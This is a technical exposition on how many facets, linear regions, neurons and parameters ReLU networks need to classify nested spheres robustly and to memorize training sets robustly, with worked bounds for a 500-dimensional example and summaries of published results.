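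A facet that may enter the inner ball can block a much larger share of the rays. If a hyperplane lies at distance t from the centre, a ray at angle φ to its normal meets it at radius t/cos φ. In high dimension, the cosine for a random ray is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d, so a hyperplane at distance about R/√d meets many rays near radius R. Such a hyperplane crosses roughly 0.48·τ/R of all rays inside the shell, the largest share for any hyperplane when the shell is thin. The covering argument then gives only a bound of order R/τ. In the example, R/τ is 23, each facet can block about 2.1% of the rays, and a classifier with a robust test error of at most 1% on each class needs at least 47 facets.

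The drop from 10¹⁹⁹ to 47 shows how much the proof depends on perfect correctness, but not that about 50 facets are enough. A hyperplane at distance R/√d passes through the inner ball in about 15% of all directions, and other facets would have to undo nearly all of the resulting mistakes.

A random construction gives an upper bound on the minimum number of facets. It places a hyperplane at distance t from the centre in each of N random directions and assigns the polytope they enclose to the inner class. An inner point is robustly correct if it is at least ε inside every hyperplane, so any hyperplane that fails this condition is harmful to it. An outer point is robustly correct if it is more than ε beyond at least one hyperplane, which is then useful to it. With ε = 0.1 and t = 0.805, a random hyperplane is about 460 times as likely to be useful to a given outer point as it is to be harmful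 to a given inner point. With about 10⁷⁴ hyperplanes, an inner point has 0.01 harmful hyperplanes on average and an outer point has 4.6 useful ones. The chance that an outer point has no useful hyperplane is then e^(−4.6), or 1%. Some choice of hyperplanes must do at least as well as the average, so if the classes are equally common, there is a polytope with a robust test error of 1% or less.

For ordinary accuracy (ε = 0), the best distance is much smaller, about t = 0.235, and about 200,000 hyperplanes are enough. Like the bound of 47, these figures come from a calculation for this example, not from a published theorem. The table lists them with the earlier bounds for boundaries without errors.

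| Errors allowed (d = 500, radii 1 and 1.3) | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2 × 10⁹⁷ | at least 10¹⁹⁹ |
| 1% of the data | at most 2 × 10⁵ | at most 10⁷⁴ |

A boundary that is robust on 99% of the data can thus have fewer facets than any boundary that separates the two spheres exactly, even one that is not robust. Most of the 10¹⁹⁹ facets are needed only for the remaining 1% of the data.

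Robustness still greatly increases the number of hyperplanes this construction needs. The worst perturbation moves a point 0.1 straight towards a hyperplane, while the component of a random unit vector in a fixed direction is typically only about 0.045 in 500 dimensions. The hyperplanes must therefore lie much farther out, where each cuts off far fewer outer points. If d grows while the radii and the 1% stay fixed, the number of hyperplanes stays bounded for ε = 0, but grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ²) per dimension for a robustness ratio ρ above zero. In the example this factor is 1.34, compared with 2.50 when no errors are allowed. But the figures in the bottom row are upper limits, and a different boundary might need far fewer pieces.

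Letting the polytope cross the body's surface also helps when error is measured by volume. Hoehner reports that this reduces the smallest error achievable with a given large number of facets by a factor of order d. For a fixed error, it lowers the number of facets needed by a factor that grows faster than exponentially with d. In the best such polytopes, exactly half of each facet's area lies inside the body.

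### The ball under the Gaussian distribution

For ordinary errors and convex polytopes, the growth rate of the number of facets is known. De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2023), in *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces*, draw each of the d coordinates independently from the standard normal distribution. The length of such a point is close to √d, with a spread of about 0.7 in any high dimension, so the ball of radius √d contains about half of the distribution. They prove that the minimum number of halfspaces (a halfspace is one side of a hyperplane) needed to form a polytope that agrees with this ball on all but a small constant share of points is 2^Θ(√d), that is, between 2^(a√d) and 2^(b√d) for some positive constants a and b.

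Stricter measures of error require many more halfspaces for the same ball. De and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d^((d−1)/4) for a Hausdorff distance of 1. They also cite a result of Ludwig, Schütt and Werner that 2^Ω(d) halfspaces (at least 2^(ad) for some positive a) are necessary if the polytope may differ from the ball by at most a small constant fraction of the ball's volume. The volume measure is stricter than the Gaussian one because most of a ball's volume lies within a distance of order R/d of its surface, while the lengths of Gaussian vectors spread over a band of relative width 1/√d. In both cases the number of halfspaces is roughly exponential in R/τ, where τ is the width of the band near the surface that contains most of the points.

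The upper bound in the Gaussian theorem comes from random halfspaces. De and colleagues place the hyperplanes at a distance of order d^(1/4) from the centre, well inside the ball of radius √d. A random hyperplane cuts off a given point near the ball's surface with probability about e^(−c√d), where c depends on the permitted error. The exponent differs by a constant between points just inside and just outside the ball, so a hyperplane is several times more likely to cut off the outside points. About e^(c√d) hyperplanes therefore cut off most outside points and few inside ones. The proof gives no guarantee for points very close to the surface, which make up only a small share of the distribution.

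The lower bound relies on the total convex influence, the rate at which a set's Gaussian probability grows as the set expands about the centre. For the ball, this is about 0.56√d. De and colleagues prove that the influence is less than 7 ln s for an intersection of s ≥ 3 halfspaces that contains the centre. As the polytope expands, a facet on a hyperplane at distance θ moves outward at rate θ. The Gaussian density is so low beyond distance √(2 ln s) that all the facets there together contribute less than 2 ln s. Nearer facets move at a rate of at most √(2 ln s) and, by a theorem of Nazarov, the polytope's total Gaussian surface area is at most √(2 ln s) + 2, so their contribution is also of order ln s.

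The last step is to show that a good approximation of the ball has an influence of order √d, so ln s must be of that order too. De and colleagues prove this by expanding the ball and the polytope in Hermite polynomials, which are to the Gaussian distribution what sines and cosines are to periodic functions. If the polytope's influence were too small, the two expansions would differ in too many coefficients for the sets to agree closely enough.

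The theorem's explicit constants are very small. For an error of at most 6.25 × 10⁻⁷, it requires at least 2^(5.1 × 10⁻⁶ · √d) halfspaces, which does not exceed 2 until d is nearly 40 billion. A shorter argument improves the constants. The influence of a set is also the average of d − |x|² over the Gaussian distribution, with points outside the set counted as zero. Since |x|² has variance 2d, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that two sets which disagree with probability η have influences that differ by at most √(2ηd). For a 1% error, this leaves an influence of about 0.42√d and gives a bound of about e^(0.06√d) halfspaces. Even the improved bound is only about 4 at d = 500, so the theorem describes growth with dimension but gives no useful number for the nested spheres example.

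The theorem does not cover every ReLU boundary, because the region a ReLU network assigns to one class can have dents, holes or separate parts. Nazarov's bound on surface area holds for intersections of halfspaces, where each new hyperplane also cuts away parts of existing facets. Without convexity, the surface area can grow in proportion to the number of facets. The only remaining limit is that each facet adds at most 0.24 to the influence, so the lower bound on the number of facets weakens from exponential in √d to order √d. The covering argument gives the same order for a shell of constant thickness around radius √d.

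A polytope with exponentially many facets may have a much simpler approximation. The set of points whose absolute coordinates add up to at most √(2/π)·d has 2^d facets, but De and colleagues found an approximation with 2^O(d^(3/4)) halfspaces and proved that 2^Ω(√d) are necessary. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wider for convex sets in general. Some need 2^Ω(√d) halfspaces, and the best upper bound that covers all of them is d^O(d).

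None of these results gives an exponential lower bound on the number of facets in a robust ReLU boundary between nested spheres when a small share of errors is allowed. The Gaussian theorem applies only to convex regions and counts a point as correct if its own label is right, even if nearby points are misclassified. In the 500-dimensional example with ε = 0.1 and a 1% error on each class, the minimum number of facets therefore lies between 47 and roughly 10⁷⁴. A proof of an exponential lower bound would have to rule out boundaries where some facets cut through the inner ball and others correct most of the resulting errors.

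## Why exponentially many facets can need few neurons

The cap proof shows that a network's decision boundary needs at least 10¹⁹⁹ facets to be robust at ε = 0.1 on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A single hidden unit can create a huge number of these facets, because the boundary can bend wherever it crosses the unit's hyperplane. To turn a bound on facets into a bound on neurons, we need to know how many facets a network of a given size can have.

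### The largest number of activation cells

Each activation cell contributes at most one facet, and m hidden units allow at most 2^m cells. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) states the 2^m limit for every ReLU network, however its layers are arranged. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) notes that it also holds for convolutional networks, in which each unit reads a small patch of the image and many units share the same weights.

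For networks with one hidden layer the exact maximum is known. Suppose the hyperplanes where m − 1 of the units switch on or off are in place and we add the last one. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. The number of new cells is therefore the number of pieces that m − 1 hyperplanes can cut from a space of d − 1 dimensions. Working upwards from small cases gives a maximum of

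C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

cells, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Hyperplanes in general position, meaning that no small shift changes the number of cells, attain this maximum. For the three lines in the plane from the first example, it is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

If m is at most d, the sum equals 2^m. If m is much larger than d, it is close to m^d/d!, which for fixed d grows only as a power of m. In 500 dimensions, the sum is still almost exactly 2^m at 662 units, the number that 10¹⁹⁹ facets require under the 2^m limit. A single hidden layer of 662 units could therefore have enough cells for 10¹⁹⁹ facets, and 324 units could have enough for the 2 × 10⁹⁷ facets that plain separation requires.

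### How folding multiplies cells

With few inputs, deeper networks can have far more cells than a single layer with the same number of units. Montúfar and colleagues explain this by folding. Two units can compute the absolute value |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), which folds the input space along the hyperplane x₁ = 0 and lays one half on top of the other. If the next layer receives |x₁| instead of x₁, any bend it makes appears on both sides of the fold. More units can fold a coordinate several times, which divides the space into strips and repeats the next layer's bends in each one.

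Huchette and colleagues give an example with a single input between 0 and 1. Four units produce a zigzag function with four linear pieces, each of which takes every value from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into a second such zigzag produces four pieces inside each of the first four, or sixteen. Ten layers, with 40 units in total, produce 4¹⁰ pieces, slightly over a million.

With d inputs and L layers of w units each, Montúfar and colleagues assign w/d units (rounded down) to each coordinate in every layer but the last. Each of these layers then folds every coordinate w/d times, which lays (w/d)^d boxes on top of one another. The last layer cuts the folded space with w hyperplanes in general position. The resulting number of linear regions is

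(w/d)^(d(L−1)) · [C(w, 0) + … + C(w, d)].

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the same units can produce one more fold. Their lower bound replaces ⌊w/d⌋ with ⌊w/d⌋ + 1, provided w is at least 3d. For a network with a single input, it gives (w + 1)^L regions, which they prove is the exact maximum.

They also prove an upper bound, which depends on how many units are switched off. If j of the w units in a layer are off throughout a cell, the layer's output on that cell has at most w − j dimensions. No later layer can restore the lost dimensions. If only one unit is active, for example, the output moves along a line, and the next layer can cut the cell only into parallel slices. Applying this argument layer by layer gives at most

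Σ C(w, j₁) · C(w, j₂) ⋯ C(w, j_L)

cells. The sum runs over all choices of j₁, …, j_L in which each j is at most d, at most w, and at most w minus any earlier j. The April 2025 edition of Huchette and colleagues' survey still lists the two bounds by Serra and colleagues as the latest explicit formulas that depend only on the number of inputs and the layer widths. For two inputs and 12 hidden units, the formulas give these numbers.

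| Layout | Result | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 12 | exact maximum | 79 |
| Two layers of 6 | maximum is at least (Montúfar and colleagues) | 198 |
| Two layers of 6 | maximum is at least (Serra and colleagues) | 352 |
| Two layers of 6 | maximum is at most (Serra and colleagues) | 484 |
| Any layout | maximum is at most 2¹² | 4,096 |

This advantage of depth disappears when there are many inputs. If d is at least the total number of hidden units, a single layer reaches the full 2^m cells. Serra and colleagues prove that splitting the same units equally over two or more layers always gives fewer cells. With 324 units and 500 inputs, one layer therefore gives the most cells.

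### Facets from one hidden layer

A cell need not contain a facet, so the maximum number of facets could be much smaller than the maximum number of cells. An, Bennamoun and Boussaid (2017), in *On the Compressive Power of Deep Rectifier Networks for High Resolution Representation*, prove that for one hidden layer this is not so when m is at most d. In general, they show that the maximum number of facets is at least

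2 · [C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)] − 1

and at most the number of cells. For m up to d, the lower figure is 2^m − 1.

The construction uses hyperplanes in general position, positive output weights and a final bias negative enough to make the score negative on every bounded cell. On an unbounded cell, the score rises without limit as the input moves outwards, unless all the units are off there, which can happen on at most one cell. The boundary therefore crosses every unbounded cell except possibly that one. The hexagon in the first example arises this way, and it has one more side than the formula guarantees because the formula allows for a cell with all units off.

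For nested spheres we can combine the limit on cells with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 7. If the slack τ is at most R/16, the theorem requires at least 2^d facets, so the network has at least d hidden units. For m ≥ d, the number of cells in a one-layer network is at most (em/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. A network with N facets therefore has at least (d/e) · N^(1/d) units. Inserting the theorem's bound for N gives, for large d, about

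m ≥ (d/e) · √(R/(4τ)).

Taking the d-th root removes the exponential growth. At d = 500 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 441 units, weaker than the 662 from the 2^m limit. It becomes the stronger of the two when τ falls below about R/280.

An and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for approximating a ball with a permitted error in volume. However, they take the number of facets from a theorem about how many are sufficient, so their result applies to networks that use that many facets and does not rule out a network with fewer. Theorem 7 gives a necessary number, so the bound for nested spheres does not have this limitation.

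### A small robust classifier for nested spheres

The bounds so far leave open whether a network of moderate size can place its facets where robustness requires them. For nested spheres, such a network can do so with one hidden layer. The constructions below and the numbers derived from them were worked out for this example and do not come from a published source.

The sphere midway between the classes is the set where x₁² + … + x_d² = R². A ReLU network cannot compute t² exactly, but it can closely approximate t² with a piecewise linear function g(t). The network applies g to each coordinate, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

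Let g equal t² at points spaced h apart from −(R + τ) to R + τ, and be linear between neighbouring points. Since t² is convex, g is never below t² on this range, and it exceeds t² by at most h²/4, which it reaches halfway between neighbouring points. The sum of the g(xᵢ) therefore exceeds the squared distance from the centre by at most dh²/4.

A robust classifier must give one answer for every distance up to R − τ at which robustness is required, and the other answer from R + τ outwards. In the first case the sum is at most (R − τ)² + dh²/4, and in the second it is at least (R + τ)². (If a coordinate lies beyond the range, g continues along its last straight piece and keeps rising, so the second statement still holds.) A threshold between the two values exists if

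dh²/4 < (R + τ)² − (R − τ)² = 4τR,

which means that h must be less than 4√(τR/d).

The range has length 2(R + τ), so g needs slightly more than ½(R + τ)√(d/(τR)) pieces. If we make the number of pieces odd, the middle piece is flat, and g needs exactly one hidden unit for each breakpoint. The unit for a breakpoint at b > 0 outputs max(0, t − b), and the unit for its mirror image at −b outputs max(0, −t − b). With d coordinates and a thin shell, the network has about

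½ · d^1.5 · √(R/τ)

hidden units. For ε = 0.1 in 500 dimensions, g has 57 pieces and 56 breakpoints, so 28,000 units are enough. For plain separation (ε = 0), g has 35 pieces and the network has 17,000 units.

This is larger than the lower bound by a factor of order √d, but most of the difference comes from spacing the breakpoints evenly. The squared coordinates of a point at distance R − τ from the centre add up to (R − τ)², so only a few of them can be large, and an error that g makes only at large values of t cannot occur in all 500 coordinates at once. We can therefore allow g to exceed t² by α + βt², where α and β are small constants. The total error is then at most dα plus β times the squared distance from the centre, and this total must again stay below 4τR. The breakpoints can now be close together near zero and farther apart away from it. If we split the permitted error equally between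 the two terms, a coordinate needs about ½ ln(4d) · √(R/(2τ)) breakpoints for small τ.

For ε = 0.1, breakpoints at ±0.015, ±0.05, ±0.104, ±0.197, ±0.365 and ±0.67 are enough, which gives 12 per coordinate and 6,000 hidden units in all. For plain separation, ±0.019, ±0.095 and ±0.36 are enough, which gives 3,000 units. The number of units now grows as d · log d · √(R/τ) and exceeds the bound (d/e)√(R/(4τ)) by a factor of order log d. For networks with one hidden layer, the facet count therefore gives nearly the right number of neurons, which is not exponential.

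The network with 6,000 units is robust at ε = 0.1, so it must have at least 10¹⁹⁹ facets. The function g has 13 pieces in each coordinate, which combine into 13⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁵⁷, boxes, and the boundary has a facet in each box it crosses. The slope of g in each coordinate fixes the direction of that facet, so the whole boundary depends on a short list of slopes and breakpoints. Each hidden unit has only three nonzero parameters, which makes 18,001 with the final bias. Even counting every zero weight in a fully connected layer, P is only about 3 million.

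A network with few parameters can produce only some of the boundaries that have exponentially many facets. Montúfar and colleagues point out that the dimension of the set of functions a network can compute is at most its number of parameters. Describing N facets with independently chosen positions takes a number of parameters proportional to N. The facets around a sphere need far fewer because the sphere has a short description as a sum of squares, which the network uses. A bound based only on the number of facets is the same for this kind of boundary as for an irregular one with equally many facets.

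### What depth saves

Folding reduces the number of units further when the slack is small. Let B = R + τ, so that t runs from −B to B, and let y = |t| − B/2. Then

t² = y² + B|t| − B²/4,

and y runs from −B/2 to B/2. Two hidden units compute |t|, and what remains is to square a number from a range half as wide. Repeating the step k times leaves a square of at most B²/4^k, which the network replaces by that constant. The result is the same function g as with 2^k evenly spaced pieces, but it uses 2k units per coordinate where a single layer needs one for every breakpoint. The network also needs one unit in each layer after the first to carry the running total of the B|t| terms.

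For ε = 0.1, six folds give 64 pieces, more than the 57 required. The network has six hidden layers and 6,005 units. In general, the number of units is about d · log₂(dR/(4τ)). The table compares the constructions for radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It includes ε = 0.149, where the slack is only 0.001.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facets, at least | 2 × 10⁹⁷ | 10¹⁹⁹ | 8 × 10⁶¹³ |
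| Hidden units at any depth, at least | 324 | 662 | 2,040 |
| One layer, even spacing | 17,000 | 28,000 | 190,000 |
| One layer, uneven spacing | 3,000 | 6,000 | 43,000 |
| Folding | 6,005 | 6,005 | 9,008 |

In the first two columns, folding has no advantage over a single layer with well-chosen breakpoints. It has a clear advantage at ε = 0.149, because the one-layer networks grow with √(R/τ) and the folding network only with log(R/τ). The lower bound for networks of any depth, (d/2) · log₂(R/(4τ)), is also logarithmic in R/τ. As the slack shrinks, the folding network approaches about twice the size that the facet count requires, so no other arrangement could save much more than half of its units.

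An and colleagues approximate a circle by repeatedly folding the plane. Their first layer has four units and computes |x₁| and |x₂|, which moves every point into one quarter of the plane. Each further layer uses three units to rotate the plane by half of the remaining angle and fold it again, so the points end up in an ever narrower wedge. A point's distance from the centre is then almost equal to its coordinate along the wedge. After k folds, counting the first layer as two, comparing that coordinate with a threshold produces a regular polygon with 2^k sides. For circles with radius 1 and 3 at ε = 0.9, an octagon solves the problem and uses seven hidden units. At ε = 0.99, where a robust boundary needs at least 23 segments, a polygon with 32 sides uses 13 hidden units.

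An and colleagues extend this to d dimensions by computing the approximate length of (x₁, x₂), then combining it with x₃ in the same way, and so on. Approximating a ball takes on the order of d · log(d/η) units if the polytope may exceed the ball by a fraction η of the ball's volume. Their error bound also yields a robust classifier for the spheres at ε = 0.1, with eight folds per step and 11,477 units. This is more units than folding the squares requires, because the errors of the 499 steps multiply.

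Theorem 7 therefore does not show that robustness requires exponentially large networks. For nested spheres, such networks are unnecessary, since a few thousand units produce more facets than the theorem requires and put them in the right places. Robustness also requires far fewer extra neurons than extra facets. Going from ε = 0 to ε = 0.1 raises the lower bound on facets by a factor of about 10¹⁰², while the best one-layer construction in the table doubles in size and the folding network does not grow. These are sizes of particular networks, so they do not determine exactly how many extra neurons robustness requires, but they rule out an exponential increase.

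### Cells in random and trained networks

The maximum number of linear regions is a poor guide to the number in networks that people use. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found that with random weights and biases, as at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the segment, whatever the depth. A network with one input and ten layers of four units can have over a million regions if each layer folds the input, but with random weights the expected number is only on the order of 40.

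Their later paper on activation patterns extends the result to more inputs. Huchette and colleagues report that the expected number of regions is at most of order 2^m if m is no larger than d, and at most of order (Tm)^d/d! otherwise, where T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the parameters. Deep and shallow networks of the same size therefore have similar numbers of regions, and in some of the experiments the shallow ones had slightly more. Folding requires weights that are coordinated across layers, and random weights are not. However, Montúfar and colleagues point out that every linear region has positive volume. A small enough change to a folding network's weights cannot remove any of its regions, so such networks are not isolated exceptions.

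Hanin and Rolnick also argued, partly from experiments, that ordinary training is unlikely to increase the number of regions greatly. Later measurements reported in a survey by Huchette and colleagues found moderate changes. In a 2022 study by Cohan and others, networks learned to choose actions in a changing environment, and training increased the number of times that successive situations fell into different regions by 50%. Zhang and Wu found in 2020 that two training techniques led to more regions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, added regions particularly near the decision boundary, while batch normalization, which rescales the inputs of the units, divided the space more uniformly.

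For the nested spheres, the number of cells need not be an obstacle to robustness. Random hyperplanes are almost always in general position, so a random one-layer network with 6,000 units divides the 500-dimensional space into about 10⁷⁴⁶ cells. The robust network of the same size has only 10⁵⁵⁷, because each of its hyperplanes is perpendicular to a coordinate axis. Robustness depends on where the cells lie and on the output weights, and a random network has neither the right cell positions nor the right weights. Whether training finds them is a separate question from whether the network is large enough.

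### The difficulty of counting regions

For small trained networks, it is possible to count the regions and compare the count with a lower bound. Serra and colleagues described a trained network by linear inequalities and on/off variables, so that each solution corresponds to one activation pattern, and used a standard optimization program to list the solutions. They applied the method to networks with two hidden layers and 22 units in total, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They found early evidence that accuracy was related to the number of regions among networks with no very narrow layer. A network with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still be inaccurate.

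This approach takes too long for large networks, and probably no method is fast in every case. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region that they compare. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof builds a network whose regions are exactly the cells between given hyperplanes, and counting those cells is known to be #P-hard.

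Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is already NP-hard, if regions depend only on the function the network computes. The proof translates a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere except in small cubes around those corners of the unit cube that represent solutions of the formula. The network therefore has a single region if the formula has no solution, and at least two otherwise. A fast test for a second region would also determine whether a formula has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast test for this exists. For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give an efficient test.

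Estimating the number of regions is also hard. With three or more hidden layers, a modified network has exactly one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^d + 1 if it has one. An efficient method that always came within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1 of the true number could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, so approximating the number to within such a factor is NP-hard. A somewhat weaker result of the same kind holds for two hidden layers.

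All these results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are built to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks may be easier, citing evidence that they have fewer regions. Huchette and colleagues report that approximate counting methods, borrowed from the study of logical formulas, are about ten times as fast as exact counting and give lower bounds that hold with high probability.

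## Parameters needed to fit a finite training set robustly

Robust memorization only requires the right answer within ε of n training points. Its lower bounds are on the number of parameters instead of facets, and they concern the worst case. P parameters are enough if and only if, for every set of n points in d dimensions, some choice of parameter values fits the set robustly.

The number of parameters needed depends on ε only through the robustness ratio ρ. If a network fits a data set robustly, dividing its first-layer weights by ten gives a network that fits the same data enlarged tenfold, with balls ten times as large. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) therefore states its bounds in terms of ρ, and the conditions in other papers can be rewritten the same way.

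### Ordinary memorization

When ρ = 0, the network only has to label the n points. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2021 that about √n parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because one parameter can store many labels in its digits. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, describe a more general version of the network. Its first layer projects the points onto a line so that they land at least 2 apart, which gives each point its own integer part. The next layers find the block of neighbouring points that contains the input and supply two long integers for that block, one formed by joining the points' integer parts and the other by joining their labels. The remaining layers read both integers piece by piece, compare each stored position with the input and output the matching point's label. With about √n blocks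 of √n points each, the network has about √n integers to store and √n points to read.

A bound on the VC dimension shows that no smaller power of n is enough. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that ReLU networks with P parameters have VC dimension at most cP² for some constant c. This holds because the VC dimension is at most of the order of the number of parameters times the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the output, which is about P. If networks with P parameters can fit every set of n labelled points, they can label n points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least n. Hence n ≤ cP², so P is at least √(n/c).

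The √n figure excludes the input layer, which has at least one weight per coordinate, so the full count is of order √n + d. For the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, √n is about 224, so d dominates. Only a deep network can keep the first term at √n. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, cite a result of Bartlett and others that a network with L layers needs at least order n/(L log n) parameters, so a shallow network needs nearly n.

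Any parameter count of order √n, robust or not, also assumes that the points are not too close together. The VC argument uses only one set of n points that the networks can label in every way, but memorization requires them to do this for every set of n points. Yang and Yang report a 2026 result of Siegel that order n parameters are necessary, even with two labels, if the separation can be exponentially small in n compared with the extent of the data.

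### Labels inside the robust balls

A robust network must give the same label to every point in a ball around a training point, so moving the training points can change the labels of many other points at once. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) use this idea to show that robust memorization requires at least order √(nd) parameters when ρ is large enough. Kim and colleagues determined how large ρ must be, using the following version of the argument.

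Choose k of the d coordinates and put two training points of opposite class at opposite corners of a cube, at s and −s, where each of the k coordinates of s is 1 or −1. The two points are 2√k apart, so the robust balls around them have radius ρ√k. Now take k test points e₁, …, e_k, where e_j has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. If coordinate j of s is 1, then e_j differs from s by 1 in each of the other k − 1 coordinates, so it lies at distance √(k − 1) from s. If coordinate j of s is −1, then e_j lies at the same distance from −s. When ρ√k is at least √(k − 1), every test point is therefore inside one of the two balls or on its edge, and the signs in s decide which. (On the edge, the label follows because the network's output is continuous.)

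Suppose k = 3 and the three test points should have the labels plus, minus, plus. The training points are (1, −1, 1) with label plus and (−1, 1, −1) with label minus. Half their separation is √3, and each test point is √2 from the training point with its label. Any ρ of at least √(2/3), about 0.82, therefore forces the three labels.

With n/2 such pairs far apart from one another, the networks can label kn/2 test points in every possible way. Their VC dimension is then at least kn/2, and the quadratic limit makes P at least of order √(kn). The condition on ρ allows any k up to 1/(1 − ρ²), which gives

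P ≥ c′ · √(n/(1 − ρ²)) for ρ ≤ √(1 − 1/d),

where c′ is a constant. Since k cannot exceed d, the bound stops growing at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), where it reaches order √(nd).

This is a modest increase for most values of ρ. The formula exceeds √n by a factor of 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. In 3,072 dimensions, it reaches the full factor of √d, about 55, only when ρ is at least 0.9998. Li and colleagues state the bound of order √(nd) without a range for ρ, but it cannot hold for very small ρ, because a network of order √n + d parameters is then enough.

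### Networks that store every training point

Li and colleagues also prove that about nd parameters are enough for two classes if ρ is below 1/2. More exactly, for data in the unit ball, the number of non-zero weights is of order nd·log(d/ε) plus n times a power of log(n/ε). The exponential lower bounds in the same paper apply to unseen data, not to a finite training set. The network they use to fit the training set has a width of order nd, which they suggest might explain why wider networks are easier to train robustly. However, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a width of d + 6 is enough for every ρ below 1, if the network is deep enough.

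Yu and colleagues give an explicit network for every ρ below 1 and any number of classes. They measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, so the ball of radius ε around a training point is a cube. For each training point, the network computes how much each coordinate of the input differs from that of the training point, and adds up any excess over ε. This sum is zero on the training point's own cube. Training points of different classes differ by at least the separation s in some coordinate, so the sum is at least s − 2ε on the cube around any point of another class. The classes are labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on. The network subtracts a suitable multiple of the sum from the training point's label, which gives a function that equals the label on the point's own cube and is at most zero on the cubes of all other classes. The network outputs the maximum of these functions over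 all training points.

The network has width 3d + 1 and (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters, or 1.84 billion for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Its largest weights are proportional to 1/(s − 2ε), so they become very large as ρ approaches 1. For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid such large weights with a second network that has order nd·log d non-zero parameters and the smallest Lipschitz constant that guarantees robustness.

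The first network has 2n hidden layers with up to 3d + 1 units each, so its full weight matrices contain up to about 8.5 trillion numbers, most of them zero. Kim and colleagues count all entries because software usually stores them all, which gives a total of order nd² instead of nd.

For two classes and Euclidean distance, the nearest-neighbour rule leads to a much smaller network. This construction and its numbers do not come from a published source. The squared distance from an input x to a training point xᵢ is |x|² − 2aᵢ(x), where

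aᵢ(x) = x·xᵢ − |xᵢ|²/2

is an affine function of x. The term |x|² is the same for all training points, so the nearest one has the largest aᵢ. The score is the largest aᵢ in one class minus the largest in the other. Its sign is right on every robust ball for any ρ below 1.

ReLU layers can find a maximum by comparing numbers in pairs, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). Each pair takes two units, one to compute the difference and one to carry a. The first layer has nd weights. The later layers have about ⅔n² weights in total, nearly all of them zero. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, the network has 154 million non-zero parameters, or 1.8 billion including zeros. If n is much larger than d, the network can instead process d training points at a time and pass the input along, which keeps the total number of parameters, including zeros, at order nd·log d.

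These networks may not be the smallest for a particular data set, and finding the smallest can be hard. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can fit a given data set robustly.

### The width of the first layer

The VC argument hardly distinguishes ρ = 0.5 from ρ = 0. Kim and colleagues obtain a much larger bound at such values from the first hidden layer alone. They construct a data set for which every robust network has at least

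ρ² · min(n − 1, d)

units in that layer, however many layers follow.

The proof is simplest for n − 1 = d. One class consists of the origin, and the other consists of the d points e₁, …, e_d. The separation between the classes is 1, so the robust balls have radius ρ/2. Suppose the first layer has m units. Each unit depends on the input only through a weighted sum, so the network gives the same answer for any two inputs with the same m sums.

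The vectors that can be added to an input without changing any of the sums form a subspace of dimension at least d − m. The difference between a point in the ball around e_j and a point in the ball around the origin can be any vector within distance ρ of e_j. None of these differences may lie in the subspace, so the subspace must be at least ρ away from every e_j.

Any subspace of dimension d − m lies within √(m/d) of some e_j, because the squared distances from e₁, …, e_d to the subspace add up to m, so the smallest is at most m/d. Robustness therefore requires ρ ≤ √(m/d), or equivalently m ≥ ρ²d. For example, in three dimensions with a single unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the invisible directions form a plane at distance 1/√3 from all three points, so robustness is impossible for ρ above 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

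If n − 1 is larger than d, Kim and colleagues put the remaining points at 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, with the same label as e₁. These points don't change the separation or increase the bound, which stops growing at n = d + 1.

For d = 3,072, n = 50,000 and ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least 768 units, which have 768 × 3,072, or about 2.4 million, weights. The extra width is needed for robustness, since one hidden unit is enough to memorize the same data set. That unit outputs max(0, x₁ + … + x_d), which is 0 at the origin and at least 1 at every other training point, so a threshold of ½ separates the classes. This network has 3,075 parameters, but it is robust only for ρ below 1/√d, or about 0.018.

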